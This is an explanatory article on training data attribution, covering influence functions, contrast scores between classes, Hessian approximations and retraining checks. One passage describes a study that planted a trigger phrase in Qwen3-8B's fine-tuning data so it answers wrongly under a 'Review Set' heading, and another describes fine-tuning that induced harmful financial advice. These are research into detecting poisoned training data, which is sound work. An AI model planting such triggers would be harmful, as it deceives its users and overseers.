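# Tracing a model's different behaviour on two classes to its training data

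## What it means to trace a difference between two classes to training data

Training data attribution methods score each example in a machine-learning model's training set by how much it contributed to something the trained model does. They are mostly used to explain a single output, for example by finding the documents that led a language model to state a fact, or the mislabelled picture that led a classifier to a wrong answer. They can also be used to look for the training examples that make a model treat one set of inputs differently from another.

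*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh et al., 2024) uses CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, for the task of sorting faces into "old" and "young". It explains why a classifier would fail on old women but not on old men. The training set has a surplus of old men and young women, so gender is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. A model that minimises its average error can rely on gender and do well overall while doing poorly on old women and young men. This explains the failure at the level of the whole dataset, whereas attribution aims to identify which photographs contribute to it and by how much.

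### Attribution as a counterfactual

To say that a photograph contributed to the failure is to make a claim about a model that nobody has trained, the one that would have come out of the same process without that photograph. Write M for the measured behaviour, the number whose cause is in question. The score of a training example z is then

score(z) = M(model trained with z) − M(model trained without z).

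A positive score means that the example pushed M up. When M is a loss, which falls as the model improves, the order of subtraction reverses. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) defines exact influence as the loss without the example minus the loss with it, so a positive value marks a helpful example. Computing exact influence takes one retraining per training example, so most methods estimate it. The best known, influence functions, use gradients and need no retraining.

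Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, list three things the definition leaves open: the behaviour to explain, the intervention on the example (such as deleting it or giving it more weight), and the training process that follows. They tested whether these choices matter on a small image classifier for which they could compute the effects exactly, so the differences they found were not due to estimation error. Ranking training examples by their effect on the loss gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on the logit, the model's raw score for a label before conversion to a probability. Ranking them by their effect on a hard margin, the correct label's lead over its strongest rival, also gave a different order.

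The same team then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on science questions after planting some examples with wrong answers and others with mismatched explanations. They measured how well attribution scores separated the planted examples from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the wrong answers, the result was 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the attribution method, when the measured behaviour was the answer's logit or margin, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when it was the loss on the explanation. For the mismatched explanations, the loss on the explanation worked better. Anyone asking why a model treats two classes differently therefore has to choose a numerical measure of that difference before computing attribution scores.

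"Class" can mean three things here. It can be a label, such as "dog" or "fish" in an image task. It can be a subgroup within a label, such as old women or old men, who share the label "old". For language models, it is often a type of prompt, such as harmful requests with formatting instructions, which can be compared with harmful requests without them.

### Subtracting one class's scores from the other's

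The contrast score is a training example's score for one class minus its score for the other. Let class A be old men and class B old women, and let the measured behaviour be the model's average margin in favour of the correct label, "old". Suppose two training photographs come out like this:

| Training example | Score for A | Score for B | Contrast (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
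| 2 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.15 |

On class A alone, example 1 has a much larger effect than example 2. It might be a clear portrait of an elderly face that helps the model with old people of either sex. Removing it would lower both margins by about 0.3 and barely change the gap. Example 2 has little effect on old men but pushes the model towards the wrong label for old women, so removing it would shrink the gap by 0.15. Even a photograph of a young woman labelled "young" could have this effect, by strengthening the model's link between women's faces and youth.

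A contrast score doesn't show the two scores it is computed from, though. An example with scores of 0.40 and 0.25 has the same contrast as example 2, but deleting it would narrow the gap by making the model worse on both classes.

The idea of subtracting two influences comes from work on text generation. In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) looked for the training examples behind factual errors in machine-written summaries. They scored each training example for the erroneous summary and subtracted its score for a human-corrected version. After they removed the top-scored examples from a set of New York Times articles and retrained, invented names fell by 70%, compared with 20% for the best competing method. Not all of this reduction is due to the subtraction, since they also replaced the usual gradient estimate and trained a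 second model to generalise from the scores.

Ladhak and colleagues add that subtraction helps little in binary classification, where raising the probability of one answer must lower the probability of the other. This applies to two answers to the same input. When comparing two groups of inputs, subtraction is informative even if the model has only two labels, because a training example can raise the margin for old men without changing it for old women.

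When the effect of a change in training data is measured by retraining, the effect on the difference between two classes is exactly the difference between the effects on each class. An estimated score has this property only if it is linear in the measured behaviour, meaning that the score for a weighted combination of behaviours, such as those on several test inputs, is the same weighted combination of their individual scores. Plain gradient scores are linear because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. Jain and colleagues rely on the same linearity when they average scores within a subgroup. A ratio of two error rates is not a weighted combination of them, so subtracting scores does not give the score for the ratio.

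Normalisation breaks linearity in a way that is easier to miss. Many methods divide each score by the lengths of the two gradients that enter it, which turns the score into a cosine. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) explains that training examples with unusually large gradients otherwise rank near the top for many unrelated queries, where a query is the test input or output under study. Dividing by the length of the training example's gradient does not change the sign of a contrast, because both scores are divided by the same number. Dividing by the length of the query's gradient can change the sign, because each class has its own query gradient. Suppose a training example has raw scores of 0.60 for class A and 0.20 for class B, a contrast of 0.40. If the query gradient has length 4 for A and length 1 for B, the scores become 0.15 and 0.20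 and the contrast becomes −0.05, so an example that widened the gap between the classes appears to have narrowed it.

The two classes' gradients are likely to differ in length in the very cases where someone would want to compare the classes. With the standard training loss, a query's gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident of the right answer, so the class on which the model fails tends to have the longer gradient. Differences between cosine scores can still rank examples usefully, but they do not estimate how much removing examples would change the gap between the classes.

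Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification*, offer some evidence for such rankings. They generated synthetic scans to enlarge a tiny training set for telling malignant from benign breast images, and asked which synthetic images helped. Influence on the validation set as a whole did not correlate with the classifier's performance. When they measured influence on each class separately, synthetic malignant images had positive influence on real malignant images and negative influence on benign ones. A larger gap in influence between the classes, relative to its spread, correlated weakly with lower validation loss (−0.24, or about 6% of the variance).

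### More than two classes

Ten classes form forty-five pairs, so it is simpler to keep a score for each class than to subtract the scores for every pair. *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?* (Nahin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives each training example a category-wise influence vector, with one entry per class. If every entry is positive, the example helps all classes. If no entry is positive, the example harms or has no effect on each class, so deleting it should not hurt any of them. If some entries are positive and others negative, the example helps some classes and harms others.

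They checked this reading on synthetic points in two colours, with 70 labels deliberately flipped. The mislabelled points had negative values for both colours, while most of the clean ones helped one colour and hurt the other. Even if every example in a dataset helps one class and hurts the other, there may still be room to improve both. For instance, examples with entries (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.2) each hurt one class, but if their effects are additive, their combined effect is (0.2, 0.1), which helps both.

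In their main experiment, Nahin and colleagues used two image datasets and two text datasets with four to ten classes. For each class, they removed the 10% most helpful training examples, retrained, and measured accuracy on every class. They then did the same with the most harmful 10%. As the scores predicted, removing helpful examples lowered accuracy on the targeted class and removing harmful ones raised it. Effects on the other classes were more mixed. Across all pairs of targeted and affected classes, the rank correlation between summed influence and the change in accuracy exceeded 0.8. That is a strong result for an estimate made without retraining, but it includes the targeted classes, where agreement was clearest, so it doesn't show how well the scores predict effects on the other classes.

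Nahin and colleagues sum influence over all the validation examples in a class, so a class with more examples will have larger entries because of its size. *Towards Dys-XAI* (2026), which applies attribution to a model that grades the severity of a speech disorder, instead uses a four-by-four table of averages. Each entry is the mean influence of a training recording at one severity level on test recordings at another. For old women, a small group in a skewed dataset, it is safer to average each class's influence before subtracting.

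### Confounding in the model and in the scores

Confounding means that two possible causes occur together, so a researcher cannot tell from the data or the scores which one is responsible. It can arise at two points, which require different responses.

The model may have learned from confounded data. In the skewed photographs, gender and age are correlated, and the classifier learns to use gender as a shortcut. An accurate attribution method will then identify the photographs that caused this, and so expose a fault in the model.

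The scores can also mislead when nothing is wrong with the model, because the two classes may differ in more than the property under study. Old women and old men in a test set may differ in lighting or picture quality as well as in gender, and two types of prompt may differ in topic, length or difficulty. A training example can get a high contrast score by matching any of these differences. If one class is so much harder that its loss gradients are several times longer than the other's, the contrast ranking mostly repeats the ranking for the harder class. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) warns that a high score may reflect a feature that merely accompanies the property under study. To avoid this, it uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ only in that property, and tests contrast scores on them against controlled training data.

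Surface resemblance often causes attribution errors. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that scoring training text against single test examples favours similar wording over similar meaning, and they propose scoring it against a direction in the model's internal activations that represents the concept. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured these errors in a setting where the right answer was known. They taught a language model invented functions, each of which always returns the same value, so that only the documents about those functions could be the source of the knowledge. They then tested whether attribution methods could find those documents.

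TRAK, a gradient method, recovered about 90% of the sources when each function had one document. It recovered under 10% when each function had fifty documents that paraphrased one another. EK-FAC's recovery fell from 70% to 45%. EK-FAC is a widely used approximation for influence functions. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, which were documents in the same format as the test questions but about irrelevant functions. TRAK's recovery dropped to nearly zero, and EK-FAC's also fell.

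They traced much of the problem to averaging. Only a few words in a document carry the evidence, and a score over the whole text dilutes it. The usual loss makes this worse by giving little weight to words that the model already predicts with confidence. Changing the loss and counting only the top-scoring words raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods, so some of this confounding can be fixed. However, the invented functions have distinctive names, which a keyword search also found easily, and a difference between two classes is rarely marked by such distinctive words.

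Some training examples score high for every prediction. Nematov and colleagues observe that mislabelled or ambiguous examples tend to appear as explanations for any prediction because they strongly shape the boundary between classes. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) cites earlier work that ties the effect to high training loss. Bad estimates are not the only cause. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) measured influence within a limited set of training examples by actually training the model further, and the same two examples were the most influential in almost all cases.

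Subtracting the scores cancels whatever an outlier adds equally to both classes, but an outlier can still rank high. One with scores of 3.0 and 2.8 has a contrast of 0.2, which is small compared with its overall influence but enough to rank it above example 2 in the table above. Penalising examples for their overall influence would lower its rank, but Nematov and colleagues object that such examples are sometimes the informative ones, particularly when the prediction being studied is ambiguous.

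### Checking the scores by retraining

The direct check is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one example, training again, and comparing the result with the score. This takes a lot of compute, and the result is noisy. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that the same training set produces different models depending on the random starting weights and the order of the data, so variation between runs can hide the effect of one deletion. Averaging over many runs solves this but requires even more compute. To test 50 deletions from a set of 1,024 short texts, *LoRIF* (2026) repeated everything with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs of a small language model.

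Leave-one-out also misses the combined effect of examples. If a model learns the same shortcut from fifty photographs, deleting one changes almost nothing, so each seems to matter little. It is better to estimate the effect of removing a whole set. However, choosing that set by adding up individual scores ignores every interaction between examples, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains.

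For these reasons, most reliable experiments use a remove-and-retrain test. The researcher deletes the top-scored examples as a group, retrains the model and measures the behaviour. For a question about two classes, the researcher needs to measure both the gap between the classes and the level of the behaviour on each, because a deletion that ruins the model on both classes would also close the gap.

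The test needs a random-removal control, a second run that deletes the same number of examples at random. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 samples of reckless financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations, after which it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Deleting the 6,000 examples that EK-FAC scored highest cut the rate to 12.2%, but deleting 6,000 at random, which removed about half of the bad advice, cut it to 13.9%. About three-quarters of the drop with EK-FAC therefore came from training on less data. When a language model read and graded each example instead, deleting its top 6,000 cut the rate to zero.

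Even a random-deletion control can be too weak for a gap between classes. If the top-scored photographs are mostly of young women, deleting them changes the balance of the training set, while deleting photographs at random leaves it roughly the same. The gap might then close through rebalancing alone, regardless of which photographs of young women were deleted. Deleting the same number of photographs of young women at random would show whether the top-scored ones affect the gap more than others do.

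## Dogs and fish: influence functions on a two-class image task

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models and small datasets. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. In one demonstration, they trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

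One model was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel (an RBF SVM), which compares images by the distance between their pixels. The other used Inception v3, a neural network already trained to recognise everyday objects. Koh and Liang froze every layer except the last, so training meant fitting a logistic regression to the features Inception computes for each image.

They then picked a photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly, and estimated how each training image affected the loss on that photograph. In the SVM, influence decreased with pixel distance from the test image. Fish close to the test image mostly helped and dogs mostly hurt. In the Inception classifier, pixel distance mattered much less, and images of either animal could help or hurt. Some of the most helpful training images were dogs that had little in common with the test fish.

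The two models therefore reached the same correct answer in different ways. The SVM worked roughly like a vote among training images with similar pixels. The Inception classifier used higher-level visual features, and Koh and Liang concluded from its two most helpful training images that it had learned the distinctive look of clownfish. Dog images can also help a classifier recognise fish, because they help it learn the boundary between the two classes.

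The difference between the models shows up across all 1,800 training images, but the clownfish interpretation is based on two of them. Photographs of fish also tend to share backgrounds such as water, and the experiment didn't separate the animal from its surroundings. The experiment explained the prediction for one fish image, which is a narrower question than why a model treats fish and dogs differently.

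Koh and Liang used influence to make changes to training images that were too small to see, then retrained the last layer. Altering one training image flipped the prediction on 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, and altering ten flipped all but one. The gradients behind the scores clearly carry information about training. However, Koh and Liang did not delete the top-scored dogs and fish and retrain, and an alteration designed to do damage is a different intervention from a deletion.

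Another of Koh and Liang's experiments is closer to a comparison between subgroups, and the correct answer was known. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Only 24 were children under ten, of whom three had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned and being a child became a spurious predictor of return. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause wasn't clear from the coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the indicator for being a child. But when they computed influence on one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

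### Deriving the influence function

The influence function replaces the 1,800 retrainings that exact scores for the dogs and fish would need with a calculation at the trained model.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) for its loss on a training example z, and R(θ) for the average loss over all n training examples. Training finds θ̂, the parameters that minimise R. Now give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

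R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

The minimum moves from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

If ε is small, so is Δ, and ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ minimises R. Dropping terms that shrink faster than ε leaves

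HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

By the chain rule, the measured behaviour M changes by ∇M(θ̂)ᵀΔ. Each example starts with weight 1/n, so deleting z means setting ε to −1/n. The score, M with the example minus M without it, is then

score(z) ≈ −(1/n) ∇M(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

If M is the loss on a test image, a training example with a negative score is helpful. For a comparison between classes, M can be the difference between their average margins. The slow part, H⁻¹∇M, then needs computing only once, and each training example adds one dot product.

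The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set. Suppose a model has two features that nearly always rise together, with H = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]. A training fish has feature values (1, 0.2) and the test fish has (0.2, 1). The plain product of the two is 0.4, which suggests that the training fish helps. With H⁻¹ in between, the product is −2.8, so the training fish hurts. Many other images already determine the two features' combined weight, but few determine how to divide it between them. The training fish shifts weight from the second feature to the first, and the test fish depends on the second.

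Koh and Liang found the same effect when they trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared to help with a test 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt, but many of the 7s turned out to be harmful once H⁻¹ was included. Pixel values are never negative, so without H⁻¹ the sign of the score depends only on whether the labels match. Inception's final features are never negative either, so leaving out H⁻¹ would have made every photograph appear to help its own class and hurt the other, and the analysis could not have found the helpful dogs.

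### Approximating the Hessian

For a model with p parameters, H has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million parameters, H would have about 650 trillion entries. In a neural network, H may not have an inverse, because the loss is flat or curves downwards along some directions in parameter space.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews the usual remedies. To guarantee an inverse, researchers replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters and so has no negative eigenvalues, and then add a small constant λ to its diagonal (damping). To avoid storing the matrix, they use the LiSSA algorithm, which builds up the product H⁻¹∇M through repeated small corrections, sometimes thousands, each computed from a batch of training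 examples.

Gradient similarity needs the least computation because it replaces H⁻¹ with the identity matrix, leaving the dot product of the two gradients. Up to a scaling factor, this estimates how one more training step on z would change the measured behaviour. TracIn computes the same product at several checkpoints saved during training, multiplies each by the learning rate at that point, and adds them up. It can therefore detect the influence of an example that affected the model early in training but has almost no gradient by the end. However, it ignores how later training steps can amplify or undo the effect of an earlier one.

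EK-FAC approximates the curvature. In a layer of a neural network, the gradient for the weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC builds, treats these two as statistically independent and ignores interactions between layers. Each layer's curvature matrix then becomes the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one for inputs and one for outputs. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so only the small matrices need inverting. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and so a million weights, the full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have two million in total. EK-FAC keeps the directions that the small matrices give and re-estimates the curvature along each from actual gradients.

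Although these methods share a form, the choice between them can matter. Li and colleagues compared the exact effect of one training step with the inverse-Hessian score in a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures with ten labels. The rank correlation between the two was 0.043, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

*Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets* (2020) compares three methods on the dog-and-fish task, using a photograph of a white dog as the test image. Some of the supporting dogs appeared in more than one method's selection, but the methods tended to choose different fish. This hints that methods diverge more on examples from the opposite class, which is awkward for anyone studying a difference between classes because those examples are often the interesting ones.

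### The fragility debate

The derivation assumes that training has reached the single minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. This holds for logistic regression with regularisation but not for neural networks. Koh and Liang tested a small network of 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, and still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for the 100 most influential examples.

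Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that this success did not carry over to larger networks. On handwritten digits, the correlation with retraining was 0.95 for a small network and 0.24 for ResNet-50. Training settings also affected the correlation. In a tiny network for which they could compute the Hessian exactly, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it, so approximating the Hessian can't explain all of the failure.

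Accuracy also depended on the test image. For LeNet, an early image network, the correlation was 0.83 on the digit with the highest loss and 0.28 on a digit with median loss. For ResNet-18 on colour photographs, it fell similarly, from 0.64 to 0.25, but for another network it barely fell. Each figure comes from a single test image, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds, a contrast score subtracts a poor estimate from a better one whenever a model's loss is high on one class and low on the other.

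On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15, but here they doubted the retraining as well. Two more passes through the complete training set changed the loss on one test image by 0.68. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the estimates accurately approximate something other than the result of retraining. Retraining usually starts from the original random weights, whereas an influence function describes a small move from the trained ones. Damping penalises moving far from the trained weights. Because most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer. These three differences accounted for most of the mismatch. Errors from linear approximation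 and from solving for the inverse were at least ten times smaller in most networks.

Bae and colleagues named the quantity that influence functions do estimate the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of parameters θ that minimises

average D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ are the trained parameters and f(xᵢ, θ) is the model's output on training input xᵢ. The function D, a Bregman divergence, penalises any change from the trained model's own predictions. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, and the last keeps the parameters close to where they were. In other words, the model forgets z while changing as little else as possible.

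They compared influence estimates with all three quantities on handwritten digits, deleting 20 random training examples one at a time. These are the correlations for the change in test loss:

| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
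| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Influence functions agree strongly with the PBRF, though a little less so for rankings (0.52 for LeNet). But this agreement justifies influence functions only under a narrower interpretation. Suppose a classifier sorts faces by age and uses gender as a shortcut. Training without certain photographs might have produced a model that used a different rule altogether. The PBRF stays close to the existing model, so it measures how much the existing rule would change.

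Later work adopted this view. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applied EK-FAC to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, treats the PBRF as its target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a response to the poor performance of the original formulation. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges new estimates against it rather than against the response to the actual training objective. A good result on such a test shows that the approximation is sound, but not whether it matches the effect of retraining.

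### Training as a random process

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) offered another defence, based on the variation between training runs. They treated each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models and asked how deleting an example would change that distribution.

On this view, a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining may reflect noise in the retraining even when the estimate is good. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that common attribution methods could closely approximate the distribution after a deletion if the comparison used many training runs. Noise may also explain part of the weak agreement with retraining in Bae and colleagues' table, since the PBRF starts from the trained model and so avoids most of the randomness of retraining.

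They also derived influence functions without assuming a bowl-shaped loss. They started from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every step of training. As training settles into a local minimum, this effect approaches the influence function plus a component in flat directions of the loss. In a small network that predicts concrete strength, the correlation between the unrolled effect and the influence function rose to about 90% late in training, and the flat directions made almost no difference to the predictions.

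The proof assumes, among other conditions, that training steps shrink steadily and that training converges to a minimum. Convergence is the doubtful condition for language models. When Bae and colleagues trained a small language model for ten passes through its data, incomplete convergence was the largest source of mismatch between influence functions and retraining.

Treating outcomes as random also changes what counts as influential. In a simple curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found one example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. They found similar examples among handwritten digits and confirmed the effect by retraining. The same could happen with a gap between classes. If every training run gave a ten-point gap in accuracy, and deleting some photographs led to no gap in half the runs and a twenty-point gap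 in the rest, the average gap would stay the same. An accurate influence score for the average gap would therefore be zero, even though the deletion could make any particular model more or less unfair.

### Influence that changes sign during training

The methods described so far give each training example one score for the whole of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that an example can help the model on a given input early in training and hurt it later. They trained a small network to list the properties of plants and animals. It learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another.

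While the network was separating animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow", because both are animals. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse on "sparrow". The influence peaked while the network was learning that distinction. Lee and colleagues confirmed the reversal by deleting examples, retraining and comparing losses throughout training.

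A similar change occurred in Pythia, a family of open language models. Very early in training, opening and closing brackets and similar marks had a positive influence on each other. The influence turned negative as the models learned to tell opening marks from closing ones. This result relies on estimated scores that were not checked by retraining.

Reversals like these are a particular problem for comparisons between classes, since they occur when a model starts to distinguish one class from another. A score computed at the end of training misses the help an example gave earlier. TracIn includes that help but sums over checkpoints, so an example that contributes 0.3 early and −0.3 later gets a total of zero, the same as one that had no influence at any checkpoint. Keeping the scores for each checkpoint separate avoids this.

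### Choosing the measured behaviour

All these methods need a number to explain, and Li and colleagues' exact comparison on FashionMNIST shows how far the choice changes the ranking. For each of 1,000 test images, they computed exactly how one training step on each of 1,000 candidate examples would change four measures of the model's behaviour. They then compared the rankings with the one for loss:

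| Measured behaviour | Rank agreement with loss | Agreement on whether an example helps or hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Hard margin | 0.747 | 82% |
| Logit of the correct label | 0.408 | 57% |

A rank agreement of 0.408 means that the two rankings put about 70% of pairs in the same order. Guessing would give about 50%, which makes the last column more striking. The logit differs so much from the loss because it ignores every other label. A training step can raise the logit for "shirt" and still make the model worse at recognising shirts, if it raises the logit for "coat" even more. The hard margin includes only the highest-scoring other label and ignores the remaining eight.

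The soft margin is usually defined as the logarithm of the odds that the model assigns to the correct label. The loss depends only on this margin and falls as it rises. Li and colleagues prove that any two measures related in this way rank training examples identically for a given test image, except that the sign is reversed.

In a task with two labels, such as dogs and fish, each label has only one rival, so the hard and soft margins are equal. Both give the same ranking as the loss. Koh and Liang would have found the same most helpful images for their fish if they had used a margin instead of the loss.

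But the proof covers one test image at a time, and the equivalence fails for differences between classes. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on a typical fish and 0.50 on a typical dog (margins of 2.94 and 0). A training example raises the fish margin by 0.5 and the dog margin by 0.1, so it widens the model's advantage on fish by 0.4 in margin. The loss, however, falls by only 0.02 on the fish, where it was already close to zero, and by 0.05 on the dog, so the same example narrows the gap in loss.

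The loss gives more weight to images on which the model is unsure or mistaken, while the margin counts a change equally even on images the model was never going to get wrong. The loss is the better guide if the concern is that the model makes more mistakes on dogs, because a large change in the margin on easy fish is then irrelevant. The margin is a more direct measure of how strongly the model leans towards each answer. It makes sense to compute both and to be wary of examples whose contrast changes sign between them. When there are more than two labels and most of the errors on one class are a single wrong label, the margin against that label fits the question better than either measure.

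Li and colleagues also tested whether the choice of measured behaviour affects the results of retraining. They gave wrong labels to 20% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and looked for the images that most harmed performance on a clean set. Of the tenth that TracIn ranked most harmful, 54% had wrong labels when the measured behaviour was the loss, and 83% when it was the logit. Removing that tenth and retraining raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the loss and 3.2 for the logit, while removing a random tenth lowered it by 1.7. With LiSSA, the logit did worse than the loss and the hard margin did best, so the best behaviour to measure also depends on the method.

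Their last experiment compared two types of prompt. They again fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions. Of these, 500 taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared under the heading "Review Set". Another 500 contained the trigger under "Practice Set" and kept the right answer. A method that matched on the trigger alone would confuse the two groups. Comparing the model's internal activations did confuse them. Of the examples it selected, 21% were harmless ones with the trigger, twice the share in a random selection.

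The trained model gave the planted wrong answer to 81% of triggered "Review Set" questions. Removing the 500 examples that TracIn scored highest for the answer's logit cut this to 5%, as low as removing exactly the 500 harmful examples. Scoring examples by the average loss over the whole response cut it only to 56%, and results varied widely between runs. Removing random examples had no effect. The logit also worked better than the loss in two other language models. In one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, the planted behaviour was weaker, and comparing activations found the harmful examples better than TracIn did with any measure.

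## Planted shortcuts in text and medical images

Li and colleagues could check their scores because they had planted the trigger themselves. Other researchers have planted spurious features to test whether attribution can reveal that a classifier uses them to separate two classes. They add something to the training data that predicts the label, such as a word at the start of a sentence or a tag on an X-ray. They train a model that relies on it, then look for signs of that reliance in the attribution scores.

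An investigator who suspects the tag can choose test images that contain it and count how many of the influential training images contain it too. Without a suspect, the investigator has to work out what the influential images have in common, which may be many things. Discovering an unknown shortcut has proved much harder, and most of the early successes confirmed one that the researchers already had in mind.

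### A prefix that predicts text length

In *Influence Tuning*, Han and Tsvetkov (2021) trained BERT, an early language model often adapted for classification, to tell short texts from long ones. They trimmed half of 1,500 sentences to about 15 words and the other half to about 25. They put "Negative." in front of 90% of the short sentences and "Positive." in front of 90% of the long ones, and gave the rest the opposite prefix.

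The model fitted its training data perfectly, but it had learned to use the prefix. Its accuracy was 76% on test sentences with random prefixes, compared with 85% for a model trained without prefixes.

To see whether attribution would reveal this, Han and Tsvetkov picked one training sentence as a probe. Suppose the probe is long and begins with "Positive." They scored the long training sentences for their influence on it and compared two averages:

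gap = average score of long sentences with "Positive." − average score of long sentences with "Negative."

If a model had learned only length, both sets should be about equally helpful to it. A positive gap means that sharing the probe's prefix makes a sentence more influential. The probe stays the same and the training examples differ, unlike in a contrast score.

The comparison works because every sentence in it has the same label. Comparing all "Positive." sentences with all "Negative." ones would mostly compare long sentences with short ones. About 75 of the 750 long sentences begin with "Negative.", and these exceptions make it possible to separate the prefix from the class. Han and Tsvetkov also assigned the prefixes at random within each class, so the two sets of long sentences should differ only in the prefix. Natural shortcuts are not assigned at random, so photographs of cows on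 beaches probably differ from photographs of cows in fields in more than the background.

For a typical probe, the gap was 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. The average over 40 probes was 0.093 at the end of training, compared with 0.019 for the model trained without prefixes. The 0.019 baseline is needed because the definition includes no threshold above which a gap indicates a shortcut.

The scores were cosines between gradients, which do not estimate the effect of deleting sentences. Han and Tsvetkov tested their interpretation by changing how the model trains, rather than by removing sentences and retraining.

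### Training the model to close the gap

If the gap reflects reliance on the prefix, shrinking it might push the model towards using length. Influence tuning alternates between ordinary training and steps that shrink the gap. On the text-length task, Han and Tsvetkov ran a round of these steps after every 50 ordinary ones. For each probe, they sampled three to five sentences with the same label and the same prefix (a₁ to aₖ), and equally many with the same label and the other prefix (b₁ to bₖ). They then adjusted the model's parameters to reduce

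J = [ (1/k) Σ I(aᵢ, probe) − (1/k) Σ I(bᵢ, probe) ]²,

where I is the influence score. J is zero when both sets influence the probe equally. Reducing it requires second derivatives, because the scores are themselves made of gradients.

Embedding tuning, a version that needs less compute, calculates the scores from only the last layer's weights for the correct label. For these weights, the gradient of the loss on a sentence is (p − 1)h, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label and h is the model's internal representation of the sentence. Since p − 1 is negative for every sentence, it cancels in the cosine, and the score becomes the cosine between two representations. Closing the gap then means that the representations of long sentences with either prefix are equally similar to the probe's.

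Han and Tsvetkov compared both versions with adversarial training, which penalises a model if a second classifier can recover the prefix from its representations. They also added a second task, in which the label depends on whether the main verb ends in "-ing". In 99.7% of its training sentences, the order of "the" and "a" gave the label away. The table gives accuracy on test sentences where the shortcut was much less reliable, averaged over five runs:

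| Training method | Text length | Verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Influence tuning | 80.5% | 88.2% |
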